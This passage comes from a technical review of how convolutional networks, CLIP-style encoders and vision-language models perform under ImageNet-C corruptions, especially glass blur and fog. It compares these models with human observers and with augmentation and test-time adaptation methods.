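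In Roy and colleagues' tests on ImageNet-C at level 5, RDumb lowered error on glass blur to 65.8%, compared with 84.7% for re-estimation alone, so the strongest glass blur leaves more usable information than re-estimation can recover. Glass blur still had the second-highest error of the 15 corruptions, after defocus blur. RDumb also lowered error to 40.4% on fog and 57.7% on contrast.

Using confidence to guide adaptation is risky because a network can become more confident in its mistakes. When Roy and colleagues ran Tent through all 15 corruptions in sequence without resetting it, its error rose from 71.5% on the first to 99.4% on the last. Guha Majumdar and Saha saw no such collapse on CIFAR-10-C, but their sequence had only 256 batches, while the one on ImageNet-C had more than 11,000. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) describes an even longer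 test that repeats the standard sequence 20 times.

Researchers had identified most of the other difficult conditions by 2023. *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (2023) lists mixed corruptions, small batches and uneven classes, and recommends normalisation that does not depend on the batch. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) reports that Tent works much worse on a ResNet-50 with batch normalisation when batches have fewer than eight images, while networks with group or layer normalisation are steadier. *Test Time Adaptation Using Adaptive Quantile Recalibration* (2025) accordingly covers networks with all three kinds of normalisation. The harder tests in *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) use mixed corruptions, uneven classes and a batch size of one.

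Small batches remain a problem for the newest methods. Roy and colleagues' own method has an average error of 58.1% on ImageNet-C with batches of 64 and 70.2% with batches of 16. At batch sizes of 16 and 256, *SPeaR* (2026) reports the lowest average error among the methods it compares, but its result at four is only competitive. *CAMA* (2026), which adapts models that link images to text, includes a correction for small batches. With batches of four, the correction adds 7 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, 21 on CIFAR-100-C and 11 on ImageNet-C. *The Batch Size Can Be One* (2026) addresses the extreme case, in which a network must adapt to each image as it arrives.

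## Whether the information survives: training on corrupted images and human viewers

A network can classify corrupted images poorly even when they still contain enough information to identify the class. On CIFAR-10, training on other corruptions restores most of the accuracy lost to glass blur. People also recognise most objects in photographs with blur, local scrambling or moderate noise. Much of the accuracy loss from these corruptions therefore comes from the network's unfamiliarity with them. Fog is harder to judge, because training on other corruptions barely changes accuracy on foggy images and the main human studies did not include fog.

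As with re-estimated feature statistics, success is stronger evidence than failure, because a better-prepared network or person might succeed where another fails.

### Training on blurred photographs

In *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*, Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016) considered three reasons why blur might lower accuracy: the network was trained only on sharp images, its design is unsuitable, or blurred images lack the information needed to classify them. They trained an ImageNet-trained VGG-16 for three more epochs on various mixtures of images. Their strongest defocus blur had a radius of about 5 pixels at the network's input size, within ImageNet-C's range of 3 to 10 pixels.

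The table shows the percentage of images whose correct class was among the network's five best guesses. Blur radii are in pixels before the final resizing.

| Further training | Sharp | Defocus, radius 4 | Defocus, radius 8 | Camera shake | Horizontal motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9 | 81.5 | 61.0 | 69.0 | 83.3 |
| Sharp and radius 4 | 91.4 | 89.8 | 66.9 | 73.2 | 81.1 |
| Sharp and radii 2 to 8 | 90.6 | 89.4 | 87.0 | 80.8 | 80.7 |
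| Sharp and camera shake | 90.6 | 87.8 | 82.4 | 88.8 | 88.5 |
| Radius 8 only | 16.1 | 67.0 | 88.4 | 60.5 | 28.0 |

Training on sharp images and a range of defocus blurs raises accuracy at blur radius 8 from 61% to 87%, within four points of accuracy on sharp images. The network's design stayed the same, so neither the design nor information lost to blur can explain most of the original drop in accuracy.

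The last row is the clearest case of a network failing because images are unfamiliar. A network trained further on only heavily blurred photographs classifies 88% of such photographs correctly but only 16% of sharp ones, even though a sharp photograph contains all the information in its blurred copy.

Vasiljevic and colleagues also tried removing the blur before classification, using a method that was given the exact blur they had applied. On a subset of the images, this raised the original network's accuracy from 62% to 87%, about the same as after training on mixed blurs. But the blur removed some information about where objects end. For a similar network that labeled every pixel with an object category, radius-8 blur lowered the score for overlap with the true regions from 70% to 23%, and further training raised it only to 43%.

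Training on images with one kind of blur improves accuracy on some other kinds. Training on camera shake improves accuracy on every blur in the table, while training on defocus helps with camera shake but slightly lowers accuracy on horizontal motion. Vasiljevic and colleagues point out that defocus weakens fine detail equally in all directions, whereas straight-line motion weakens it in only one. Their camera-shake training used 10,000 random paths, some of which were probably close to straight lines. That would explain why it helped with horizontal motion.

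### Training on every corruption but one

Yin and colleagues tested transfer across a wider set of corruptions on CIFAR-10. For each corruption and severity level, they trained a network on all the other corruptions at that level and tested it on the one left out. They couldn't apply motion blur or snow to the training images, so the experiment covers 13 corruptions.

Yin and colleagues also tested AutoAugment, which its developers had tuned for accuracy on clean images. They removed its brightness and contrast changes because the benchmark contains both. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five severity levels.

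| Corruption | Normal training | AutoAugment | All but the tested corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | 96.3 | 96.9 | 95.5 |
| Impulse noise | 54.3 | 85.6 | 90.2 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 76.2 | 85.0 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 78.3 | 93.4 |
| Speckle noise | 70.4 | 81.3 | 93.5 |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7 | 88.4 | 94.5 |
| Pixelation | 73.2 | 70.7 | 93.7 |
| JPEG | 80.1 | 81.4 | 88.1 |
| Zoom blur | 80.5 | 89.9 | 94.1 |
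| Contrast | 82.3 | 95.3 | 90.2 |
| Defocus blur | 84.6 | 92.3 | 95.0 |
| Elastic | 86.0 | 87.3 | 92.2 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 94.6 | 90.6 |
| Brightness | 94.9 | 96.4 | 94.1 |

Networks trained on the other corruptions but not on glass blur can classify 85.0% of glass-blurred images correctly. This training reduces the accuracy drop from 39.5 points to about 10. Accuracy was slightly higher with the low-pass filter described earlier, at 87.7%, so at least that share of CIFAR-10's glass-blurred images keep enough information to identify their class.

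Glass blur nevertheless has the lowest accuracy in the last column. Gaussian and defocus blur, which networks now classify almost as well as clean images, closely resemble some of the training corruptions. No other corruption in the set combines displaced pixels with false detail in quite the way glass blur does. Some of glass blur's remaining 10-point drop may also come from information that the scrambling destroyed. Training directly on glass blur would help separate these causes, but the experiment didn't include that.

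Fog gains only 0.6 points from the same kind of training. The other corruptions include reduced contrast, which resembles fog, but also three kinds of noise, and training on noise alone makes networks much worse on fog. The harm from the noise may have largely cancelled the benefit from the reduced contrast.

AutoAugment does much better on fog, raising accuracy to 94.6%, only 2.3 points below its accuracy on clean images. The class is therefore still recognisable in most CIFAR images with even the strongest fog. On glass blur it reaches only 76.2%, 20.7 points below clean accuracy, probably because AutoAugment varies an image's colours and geometry but never scrambles neighbouring pixels.

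The contrast between glass blur and fog is weaker on ImageNet. AutoAugment raises a ResNet-50's accuracy by about nine points on glass blur, to 50.7%, and by eight points on fog. Accuracy is still 27 points lower on glass blur than on clean images, and 12 points lower on fog.

### Augmentations that resemble the corruption

These results suggest that training helps most when the training images resemble the corrupted ones. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, measured that resemblance. They began with a network trained on CIFAR-10 and recorded how each alteration changed the features in its last hidden layer. If $\hat{f}(x)$ is the list of feature values for image $x$, an alteration $t$ has the average effect

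$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\hat{f}(t(x)) - \hat{f}(x)\right].$$

Two alterations are similar if they shift the features in similar ways, even when their programs have nothing in common. The distance between an augmentation method and a corruption is then

$$d = \min_{a \in A}\left\lVert f(a) - \mathbb{E}_{c}\left[f(c)\right]\right\rVert,$$

where $A$ is a large sample of the method's alterations and $c$ is a random instance of the corruption. Mintun and colleagues call this the minimal sample distance. It depends only on the single closest alteration in the sample, which in their CIFAR-10 experiments contained 100,000.

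Suppose a corruption shifts two features by (4, 0). One augmentation method shifts them by (4, 1) in one image out of 20 and by (0, 5) in the other 19. Another always shifts them by (2, 0). The first method's closest shift is at a distance of 1 from the corruption's and the second's is at a distance of 2, although the first method's average shift, (0.2, 4.8), is much further away.

The minimum is a sensible choice because a network can learn from rare examples. When Mintun and colleagues trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, error on impulse noise stayed low until the share of noisy training images was almost zero.

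They then built 512 augmentation methods from every combination of nine basic image changes, trained a network with each, and compared distance with error. The rank correlation was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions, including 0.69 for glass blur and 0.68 for fog. It was much weaker for brightness (0.27), JPEG compression (0.33) and pixelation (0.35).

Some augmentations are unexpectedly similar to corruptions. Overlaying shifted copies of an image resembles motion blur, and networks trained on such images do better on motion blur. Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches, is close to glass blur, which agrees with the earlier evidence that glass blur acts like noise. AutoAugment is an exception on fog, because its distance from fog doesn't predict how well networks trained with it perform.

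Variety could explain part of the correlation, because a method with more varied alterations is likely to include something close to any corruption and may also be better in general. Mintun and colleagues tested similarity more directly by restricting AugMix to subsets of its own alterations. About 100 of the alterations closest to the benchmark's corruptions were enough to match or slightly beat the full method. Using the least similar ones lowered accuracy by around five points.

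### New corruptions unlike the old ones

If augmentation helps because the augmented images resemble the test corruptions, a method that does well on the standard benchmark may do worse on unfamiliar corruptions. To check, Mintun and colleagues wrote 30 new corruptions and, separately for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, kept the ten least similar to the standard set. They chose severity levels at which a normally trained network made about as many errors as on the original benchmark. The new sets, CIFAR-10-C̄ and ImageNet-C̄ ("C-bar"), include checkerboards that hide parts of the image, bright sparkles and rippling distortions.

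The table gives average error in per cent. The CIFAR-10 network is a small Wide ResNet and the ImageNet network a ResNet-50.

| Training | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-10-C̄ | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C̄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 27.0 | 27.1 | 58.1 | 57.7 |
| AutoAugment | 19.4 | 21.0 | 55.0 | 55.7 |
| AugMix | 11.1 | 16.0 | 49.2 | 52.4 |
| Patch Gaussian | 17.0 | 23.8 | 49.3 | 56.6 |
| Photographs and stylised images | – | – | 52.4 | 55.8 |
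| DeepAugment and AugMix | – | – | 41.0 | 48.3 |

Every augmentation method has a higher error on the new corruptions. On ImageNet, Patch Gaussian's improvement over normal training shrinks from 8.8 points to 1.1, while AugMix, which produces more varied images, keeps 5.3 of its 8.9 points.

The gains also vary widely between corruptions, which the averages don't show. DeepAugment with AugMix lowers error on a repeating wave pattern from 79% to 48%, but lowers it on one of the sparkle corruptions by little more than two points. Some of the improvement on the standard benchmark is therefore general, and some comes from training on images that happen to resemble its corruptions.

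The distance measure places one new noise corruption far from the standard set, even though it looks much like impulse noise and most augmentation methods help with it. Mintun and colleagues suggest that the measure may separate the two noises because one adds bright pixels and the other adds dark ones.

### Noise that does not transfer

A network trained on one corruption can also fail on another that looks similar to a person. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch on photographs in 16 broad categories, such as dog, car and chair. They trained each network in their first set on one kind of distortion. Each network classified images with that distortion far more accurately than human observers did, but its training seldom helped much with other distortions and sometimes made its performance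 on them worse.

Uniform noise adds a random amount to every pixel, while salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white. The two look alike to people, but when a network trained on either one was tested on the other, its accuracy was close to the 6% or so that guessing would give. Training on eight distortions at once didn't solve the problem. When the researchers left out one of the two kinds of noise, accuracy on it was only 11% to 14%, compared with more than 70% for a network trained on it.

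This seems to conflict with the results on CIFAR-10, where networks that had never trained on salt-and-pepper noise (also called impulse noise) correctly classified 90% of images with it. One likely reason is that Geirhos and colleagues used stronger noise. They first reduced each image's contrast to 30%, so uniform noise of up to 0.1 in either direction, which has a standard deviation of 0.058, was equivalent to noise with a standard deviation of 0.19 at full contrast. That is nearly twice the standard deviation of the strongest Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C, and they tested noise of up to 0.9 in either direction.

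Low contrast may also have made salt-and-pepper noise too easy to learn. At 30% contrast, every original pixel lies between 0.35 and 0.65, so a pure black or white pixel must be noise. A network can learn to ignore such pixels and use the rest. That strategy doesn't work against uniform noise, which alters every pixel and often leaves its value within the original range.

High accuracy after training on a corruption proves that the information needed to classify the images survived, but not that the network has learned to recognize corrupted images in general, the way people seem to.

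### Human accuracy in the laboratory

The same study compared people with three networks trained on ordinary photographs. It used 12 kinds of image change and collected 82,880 human responses, with five or six observers in most experiments. Each photograph appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern that limited further processing in the brain. The observers then had 1.5 seconds to choose one of the 16 categories. The study grouped the networks' predictions for ImageNet's finer classes into the same categories.

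People were more accurate than the networks on nearly all the image changes. Their lead was small for low contrast and larger for uniform noise, blur and eidolon distortions (which scramble an image locally). An earlier version of the work, *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues, 2017), gives figures for AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG-16.

Noise produced some of the largest differences between people and networks. As its width rose from 0 to 0.1, human accuracy fell only from 80.5% to 75.1%, while VGG-16's fell from 89.9% to 44.0% and AlexNet's from 70.0% to 19.3%. Human accuracy dropped to 45.6% at a width of 0.35 and 16.8% at 0.6. The networks' accuracy fell to roughly 17% at widths between 0.10 and 0.19, so people tolerated at least three times as much noise.

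The eidolon experiment is the closest of these to glass blur. A setting called reach controls how strongly the program distorts the image. At a reach of 8, in the version that best preserves local structure, people classified 75.3% of images correctly and the networks averaged 38.3%. Glass blur destroys local structure, so the versions that preserve less of it are more similar to glass blur. Accuracy was generally lower on those versions, but people still did better than the networks.

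Geirhos and colleagues argue that experience can't explain this advantage, because people may have seen plenty of fog and snow but hardly any eidolons. But eidolons are meant to evoke how objects look at the edge of the visual field, which people experience all the time. People have also looked through rippled water and textured glass. A network trained only on photographs has had much less practice with such distortions, so the comparison doesn't isolate a difference in how people and networks process images.

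The gap between people and networks was less clear at low contrast. At full contrast, people, GoogLeNet and VGG-16 all scored between 91% and 94%. As contrast fell, people did better than GoogLeNet and AlexNet but not better than VGG-16. At 1% contrast, people were guessing, while VGG-16 still got 17.5% right.

The results also give a rough idea of how much harm fog's loss of contrast should do. The noise experiment reduced images to 30% contrast before adding any noise, close to the 25% that the strongest ImageNet fog leaves. Without noise, people still classified 80.5% of these images correctly and VGG-16 classified 89.9% correctly, so images at that contrast clearly keep enough information to identify a broad category. Fog's cloud pattern and ImageNet's finer distinctions between classes could make the task harder, and neither version of the study tested fog.

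Training can close the gap between networks and people, but the method may matter. According to Geirhos and colleagues, Dodge and Karam (2017) found that further training on distorted images improved existing networks but did not bring them up to human accuracy. Geirhos and colleagues trained their own networks on distorted images from the start, and these networks surpassed people. A corrupted image can therefore contain more information than human accuracy suggests.

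### People and networks across the whole range of blur

A fixed set of severity levels can make a corruption look harder or easier than it is. To avoid this, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested 14 corruptions over a continuous range of severity in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*. They recruited 7,718 people online and showed each image for 200 milliseconds, again with 16 categories. The corruptions included glass blur but not fog or reduced contrast.

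To put the corruptions on one scale, they used visual information fidelity (VIF), an estimate of how much of the original image's information a human viewer could still extract. Visual change is

$$\Delta_v = \max(0,\, 1 - \text{VIF}),$$

which runs from 0 for no loss to 1 for a complete loss. They fitted a curve to accuracy at each value of $\Delta_v$ and took the average height of the curve as the overall score. ImageNet-C's glass blur covers only a third of this range.

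The table gives those averages as percentages for an ordinary ResNet-50, before and after further training on about 12,000 images spread over the new range. The human figures are calculated from the published ratios between the network's curve and the human one. All the averages include images with almost no information left, so even an excellent viewer would score well below 100%.

| Corruption | People | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 after further training |
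|---|---|---|---|
| Glass blur | 82 | 46.8 | 64.7 |
| Median blur | 84 | 53.2 | 69.4 |
| Frost | 81 | 42.9 | 57.5 |

Median blur replaces each pixel with the middle value in its neighbourhood. People do almost as well on glass blur as on median blur, and their accuracy curves for glass, median, Gaussian and defocus blur are statistically indistinguishable. The ResNet-50 does six percentage points worse on glass blur than on median blur, and a second network, trained only on stylised images, does 19 points worse (33.4% against 52.2%). Glass blur therefore seems to be unusually hard mainly for networks.

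That second network is also much worse on glass blur than the ordinary ResNet-50 here, although it was slightly better on ImageNet-C. The ranking of networks on glass blur can therefore depend on which levels a benchmark includes. VIF also adds some uncertainty, because it models distortion as weakened detail plus added noise, which may not accurately describe randomly displaced pixels.

Shen and colleagues tested 21 networks, and none matched human accuracy over the whole range of any corruption. The gap was largest for blurs. A little more training removed about half of the ResNet-50's deficit on glass blur, which again suggests that unfamiliarity is a large part of the problem.

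People's accuracy falls slowly as a corruption gets stronger, then steeply once most of the visual information has gone. With Gaussian noise, the three best networks are more accurate than people when visual change exceeds about 0.85, so some images that people can no longer recognise still contain usable information. At the strongest eidolon distortions, both people and networks do no better than guessing.

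## Whether the pattern holds in transformers, web-trained models and vision-language models

Glass blur is still one of the more harmful corruptions for recent models, and fog one of the milder ones. CLIP, trained on images from the web, is more accurate than an older ImageNet network under both, but its advantage is about twice as large in fog. In one test, vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, lose almost no accuracy to ImageNet-C's fog, probably because the questions are much easier than choosing among 1,000 classes.

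### Transformers and web-trained classifiers

Most of the networks discussed so far are convolutional. Many recent models instead use a vision transformer, which cuts the image into square patches, often 14 or 16 pixels wide, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and combines information across patches in every layer. Several versions of CLIP use one. CLIP can also classify images without training on ImageNet's labels (zero-shot classification), by comparing each image with a short text for every class.

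*Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives CLIP's accuracy on all 15 ImageNet-C corruptions. The scores are so low that they probably come from severity level 5. The table compares some of them, in per cent, with the level 5 accuracies of the normally trained ImageNet network that Roy and colleagues tested before any adaptation.

| Corruption | Trained on ImageNet | CLIP | Difference (points) |
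|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 24.4 | 37.0 | 12.6 |
| Contrast | 5.4 | 17.6 | 12.2 |
| Impulse noise | 1.9 | 13.7 | 11.8 |
| Shot noise | 2.9 | 14.4 | 11.5 |
| Gaussian noise | 2.2 | 13.0 | 10.8 |
| Defocus blur | 17.9 | 24.1 | 6.2 |
| Glass blur | 9.8 | 15.8 | 6.0 |
| Mean of all 15 | 18.0 | 25.7 | 7.7 |

Glass blur harms CLIP more than any other corruption except the three kinds of noise and elastic transformation. Fog is the second mildest, after brightness. CLIP's advantage is 11 to 13 points on noise, contrast and fog, but only six on the two blurs.

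The order of all 15 corruptions for CLIP has a rank correlation of 0.64 with the order for the ResNet-50 in *PRIME*. Most of the disagreement comes from elastic transformation, which ranks as much more harmful for CLIP, and snow, which ranks as much less harmful. Some of it may be because the *PRIME* figures average five severity levels.

Larger transformers also do worse on glass blur than on fog. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) covers a large CLIP model and DINOv2, an encoder that learns from images without captions or labels. On one test set, glass blur lowers CLIP's accuracy by 9.1 points and fog by 3.7. With a simple classifier trained on DINOv2's features, the drops are 6.8 and 3.2 points. Frost lowers accuracy more than either, by 12.7 points for CLIP and 9.1 for DINOv2.

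The order of the corruptions doesn't depend on the transformer design. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) includes a convolutional ResNet-50 trained with DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2. This model scores 31.8% on glass blur, 39% to 42% on four other blurs, 47.6% on fog and 52.4% on contrast.

Newer encoders seem to cope particularly well with reduced contrast. *Technical note on* (2026) compares eight methods on CIFAR-10-C with three encoders. Accuracy with a ResNet-50 falls by 8 to 12 points, depending on the method, when the contrast corruption goes from level 2 to level 3. It falls by at most about 4 points with DINOv3, the successor of DINOv2, and 6 with CLIP.

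Overall robustness has improved far more than the ranking of corruptions by difficulty has changed. *DINOv3* (2025) lists a mean corruption error on ImageNet-C of 30.0 for SigLIP 2, a web-trained encoder from Google, compared with 76.7 for the ordinary ResNet-50. The DINOv3 model has an even lower error than SigLIP 2.

### Whether web images already contain the corruptions

The improvement may not mean that newer models can handle unfamiliar images. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that large web datasets already contain noisy, blurred, foggy and compressed pictures. Hendrycks and Dietterich intended their benchmark for networks trained on clean images, but a web-trained model may have seen thousands of similar corruptions before the test.

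Li and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence. First, they searched LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million captioned web images, for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related ideas. They easily found similar-looking pictures for each of the four groups. The search shows that such images exist, but not how common they are.

Second, they created six new distortions that web images should rarely contain, and found them much harder for models than ImageNet-C. This evidence is partly circular, because they chose distortions that challenged models and then set the strongest level so that either people or one particular transformer could only guess. A test built this way would be hard even if its distortions were common on the web.

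Third, they measured how far each benchmark's images lie from LAION's in CLIP's features, using the Fréchet inception distance (FID). If the two sets of images have mean features $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$, the distance is

$$\text{FID} = \lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right).$$

For a single feature, the FID reduces to $(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2+(\sigma_1-\sigma_2)^2$, the distance Schneider and colleagues used before dividing by the variance. The FID from LAION is about 40 for ImageNet-C and 70 for the new images. This supports the argument, but some of the 40 must come from ordinary differences between ImageNet's photographs and those on the web. One figure for the whole benchmark also can't show whether fog is more familiar than glass blur.

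### Results on the new distortions

The new benchmark, LAION-C, applies six distortions to ImageNet validation photographs:

- Mosaic rebuilds the picture from small tiles, each one a different image of similar colour.
- Glitched shifts horizontal segments and colour channels.
- Vertical lines redraws the picture as bent line segments.
- Geometric shapes covers it with circles, squares and stars.
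- Stickers pastes patches of other images over it.
- Luminance checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares of a grid.

Each distortion has five levels, and the test uses 16 broad categories with 273 images each. Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models, from small convolutional networks to large web-trained transformers. They also tested two vision-language models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on a subset of the images.

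The models' scores varied widely on LAION-C but levelled off on a version of ImageNet-C with the same 16 categories. Among nine models pretrained on a larger LAION dataset, the standard deviation of accuracy was about 27 points on LAION-C, compared with an average of about 10 on other common robustness benchmarks.

For comparison, 19 students classified distorted images in a dark laboratory, completing 11,400 trials in total. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds, much longer than the 200 milliseconds in Geirhos and colleagues' experiments, and could earn a bonus for accuracy. The best models matched or outperformed the best human observers.

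Familiarity with the distortions can't easily explain that result, so at least the best models have become more robust in general. Familiarity could still account for part of the high ImageNet-C scores, especially for models that do well there but poorly on LAION-C. An easier test could also give similar scores to models of different ability, even if none had seen the corruptions before.

CLIP's results do not settle whether familiarity explains the difference between glass blur and fog. The web has many photographs taken in fog and probably far fewer taken through frosted glass, which fits CLIP's larger advantage on fog. But out-of-focus photographs are also common, and its advantage on defocus blur is as small as its advantage on glass blur. The strongest defocus blur may leave too little detail for familiarity to help.

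### Fog in vision-language models

Fauzan and Surya tested five vision-language models with 2 to 5 billion parameters on 1,000 everyday photographs. They used both ImageNet-C's fog and physically based fog that thickens with distance. After applying the fog, they drew a red box around one object and asked the models to identify it from four possible answers.

The table gives accuracy in per cent. For the ImageNet-C levels, visibility is the contrast-matched median given earlier.

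| Condition | Visibility (m) | Qwen3-VL-2B | Qwen3-VL-4B | Gemma-4-E2B | InternVL3.5-2B | SmolVLM2-2.2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | – | 99 | 99 | 96 | 98 | 85 |
| ImageNet-C level 1 | 110 | 98 | 98 | 96 | 97 | 89 |
| ImageNet-C level 3 | 67 | 98 | 98 | 96 | 96 | 89 |
| ImageNet-C level 5 | 55 | 97 | 97 | 94 | 96 | 85 |
| Physical fog | 7.8 | 38 | 41 | 36 | 31 | 28 |
| Physical fog | 1.95 | 25 | 31 | 29 | 24 | 25 |
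| Blank grey image | – | 26 | 30 | 28 | 24 | 25 |

ImageNet-C's fog lowers each model's accuracy by at most about two points, and SmolVLM2 is slightly more accurate at the milder fog levels than on clean images. When visibility is 1.95 metres, the models do no better than they do with a blank image.

ImageNet-C's severity scale ends well before these models fail. Its strongest fog leaves about 24% of a photograph's contrast. In fog with a visibility of 15.6 metres, an object at the median scene distance of 13.8 metres keeps only about 3% of its contrast, yet Qwen3-VL-2B still answers 74% of the questions correctly. Many of the objects are probably closer than that and keep more contrast.

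These results don't prove that vision-language models tolerate fog better than older classifiers, because the older VGG-16 also coped well with low contrast when it had only 16 broad categories to choose from. Finer distinctions are harder. One of Zhang and colleagues' bird-species classifiers falls from 60% accuracy at fog level 1 to 51% at level 3, while the five vision-language models barely change over the same levels. But at level 3 the bird classifier still does better on fog than on motion blur (39%) or Gaussian noise (36%).

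Fog also has small effects on how well vision-language models answer questions about driving. Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, mixed each photograph with a cloud pattern, leaving between 20% and 60% of its contrast. On multiple-choice questions from French driving theory tests, the five models' scores changed by between −2.2 and +1.8 points. On open-ended questions about street scenes, they changed by between −2.8 and +2.4 points. Each test had only about 1,000 questions, so some of these changes may be due to chance. The models answered only about half of the driving theory questions correctly on clean images, so many of the errors have causes other than fog.

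### Glass blur in vision-language models

Glass blur was among the most harmful corruptions in *B-AVIBench* (2024), which tested 14 open vision-language models. On average, elastic transformation lowered scores by 18%, glass blur by 17% and shot noise by 16%, while fog and brightness were among the least harmful.

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested newer models with 49 kinds of image change, most at three strengths. Nine models answered multiple-choice questions from MMBench, which tests general visual understanding, and MMMU-Pro, which asks university-level questions. The mildest glass blur lowered average accuracy by 8.1 points on MMBench and 5.5 on MMMU-Pro. On MMBench, it was the most harmful mild change for eight of the nine models. Fog was not among the five most harmful changes for any model on either test, at any strength.

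In Saxena and colleagues' tests, glass blur became less harmful as its nominal strength increased. They treat this as evidence that visible severity is a poor guide to difficulty, but a more specific reason may be the smoothing width, which grows from 0.5 to 1.3 pixels and is the only glass blur constant they list. If the scrambling stayed the same and the program smoothed the image again afterwards, as Hendrycks and Dietterich's does, the wider smoothing at higher levels would remove more of the false detail.

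The table gives the share of this false variation that the final smoothing would remove, assuming the variation is independent from pixel to pixel. The other columns give the drop in MMBench accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over the models in each family.

| Strength | Smoothing width | False variation removed | Qwen3-VL | InternVL3.5 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.5 | 59% | 7.0 | 9.8 | 10.7 |
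| Middle | 0.9 | 90% | 5.6 | 8.3 | 8.2 |
| High | 1.3 | 95% | 4.1 | 7.1 | 5.5 |

Accuracy improves with wider smoothing, even though it also removes real detail. On CIFAR-10 too, glass blur did slightly less harm with wider smoothing for the same number of scrambling passes. Plain Gaussian blur, which removes detail without scrambling it, was not among the five most harmful changes for any model. False detail therefore seems to harm these models more than missing detail, at least at these settings.

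Saxena and colleagues suggest a different mechanism. Most vision-language models process images with a vision transformer, which divides each image into patches. Scrambling or stretching an image may change its patches so much that the model no longer represents them correctly. This could add to the harm, but it can't be the main reason glass blur is so damaging, because glass blur also harms convolutional networks, which don't use patches.

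At high strength, other changes do far more damage than glass blur. Enlarging the image by interpolation lowers accuracy on MMBench by 26 to 34 points, and elastic transformation by 23 to 29.

### Glass occlusion in videos

*GRAPE-Bench* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied 12 corruptions to videos and asked 23 open models multiple-choice questions about the videos. "Glass occlusion", which has a similar name to glass blur, was the most harmful corruption for every model and lowered accuracy by 20.1 points on average. Defocus blur came second, at 14.1 points, while fog lowered accuracy by 8.7.

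Glass occlusion, which He and colleagues made from translucent masks with soft edges, local blur and a tint, does not scramble pixels as ImageNet-C's glass blur does. It can hide part of a scene, so its first-place ranking is weak evidence about the effect of false detail.

He and colleagues caution against reading their order of the driving corruptions as a general ranking of difficulty, because each corruption has one fixed strength and applies to different source videos. The difference in source videos affects the comparison between glass occlusion and fog even more, because the glass videos show daily life and the fog videos show driving.

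The test also includes 572 real driving videos, 100 of them in fog or haze. All 30 models tested on this footage, including six proprietary ones, were more accurate in fog than in rain, in snow or at night. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most accurate model overall, scored 94.0% in fog and 86.3% in rain. But these videos have no clear-weather versions to compare them with, and the questions about the foggy ones may have been easier.

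Training on the synthetic videos raised the accuracy of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, from 84.0% to 86.8% in real fog and from 76.7% to 81.1% across all the real videos. Some of the gain may come from practice with the question format rather than with the corruptions.

### How these tests differ from image classification

Multiple-choice questions limit how much accuracy a corruption can remove. A model guessing among four answers is right 25% of the time, compared with 0.1% for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Models can also use clues in the wording. Saxena and colleagues measured this by removing the images, and the nine models still answered about 42% of the MMBench questions correctly. They therefore divide the accuracy drop by the benefit of seeing the image:

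$$\text{Relative loss} = \frac{\text{accuracy on clean images} - \text{accuracy on corrupted images}}{\text{accuracy on clean images} - \text{accuracy without images}}.$$

By this measure, the mildest glass blur removes about 17% of the benefit of images on MMBench and 45% on MMMU-Pro. The drop in points is smaller on MMMU-Pro, but images add only 12 points of accuracy there, compared with 47 on MMBench. For the ResNet-50 in *PRIME*, glass blur removes about 65% of the possible accuracy on ImageNet, averaged over settings that are mostly harsher than the mildest one.

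The size of the accuracy drop also depends on the questions. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, tested three small models on 4,000 multiple-choice questions under 19 corruptions at five levels. For 2,250 of the questions, at least one model gave the same answer at all five levels of each corruption. These questions are of little use for measuring robustness, so Sui and colleagues excluded them and built their benchmark, Bench-C, from 849 of the rest. Accuracy drops should therefore be larger on Bench-C than on an ordinary set of questions.

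Resizing can also weaken some corruptions before the model processes the image. If a corrupted photograph is shrunk from 1,344 to 448 pixels wide, a displacement of one pixel becomes a third of a pixel, and averaging nine pixels into one removes about 89% of the energy of independent noise. Resizing doesn't weaken fog, because the loss of contrast is the same at any size. Fauzan and Surya limited images to about 448 by 448 pixels, whereas other systems divide large images into several tiles and keep more detail. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) proposes that processing an image at several scales may partly compensate for blur. It also cites a comparison of 84 CLIP models in which the encoder's design strongly affected sensitivity to blur.

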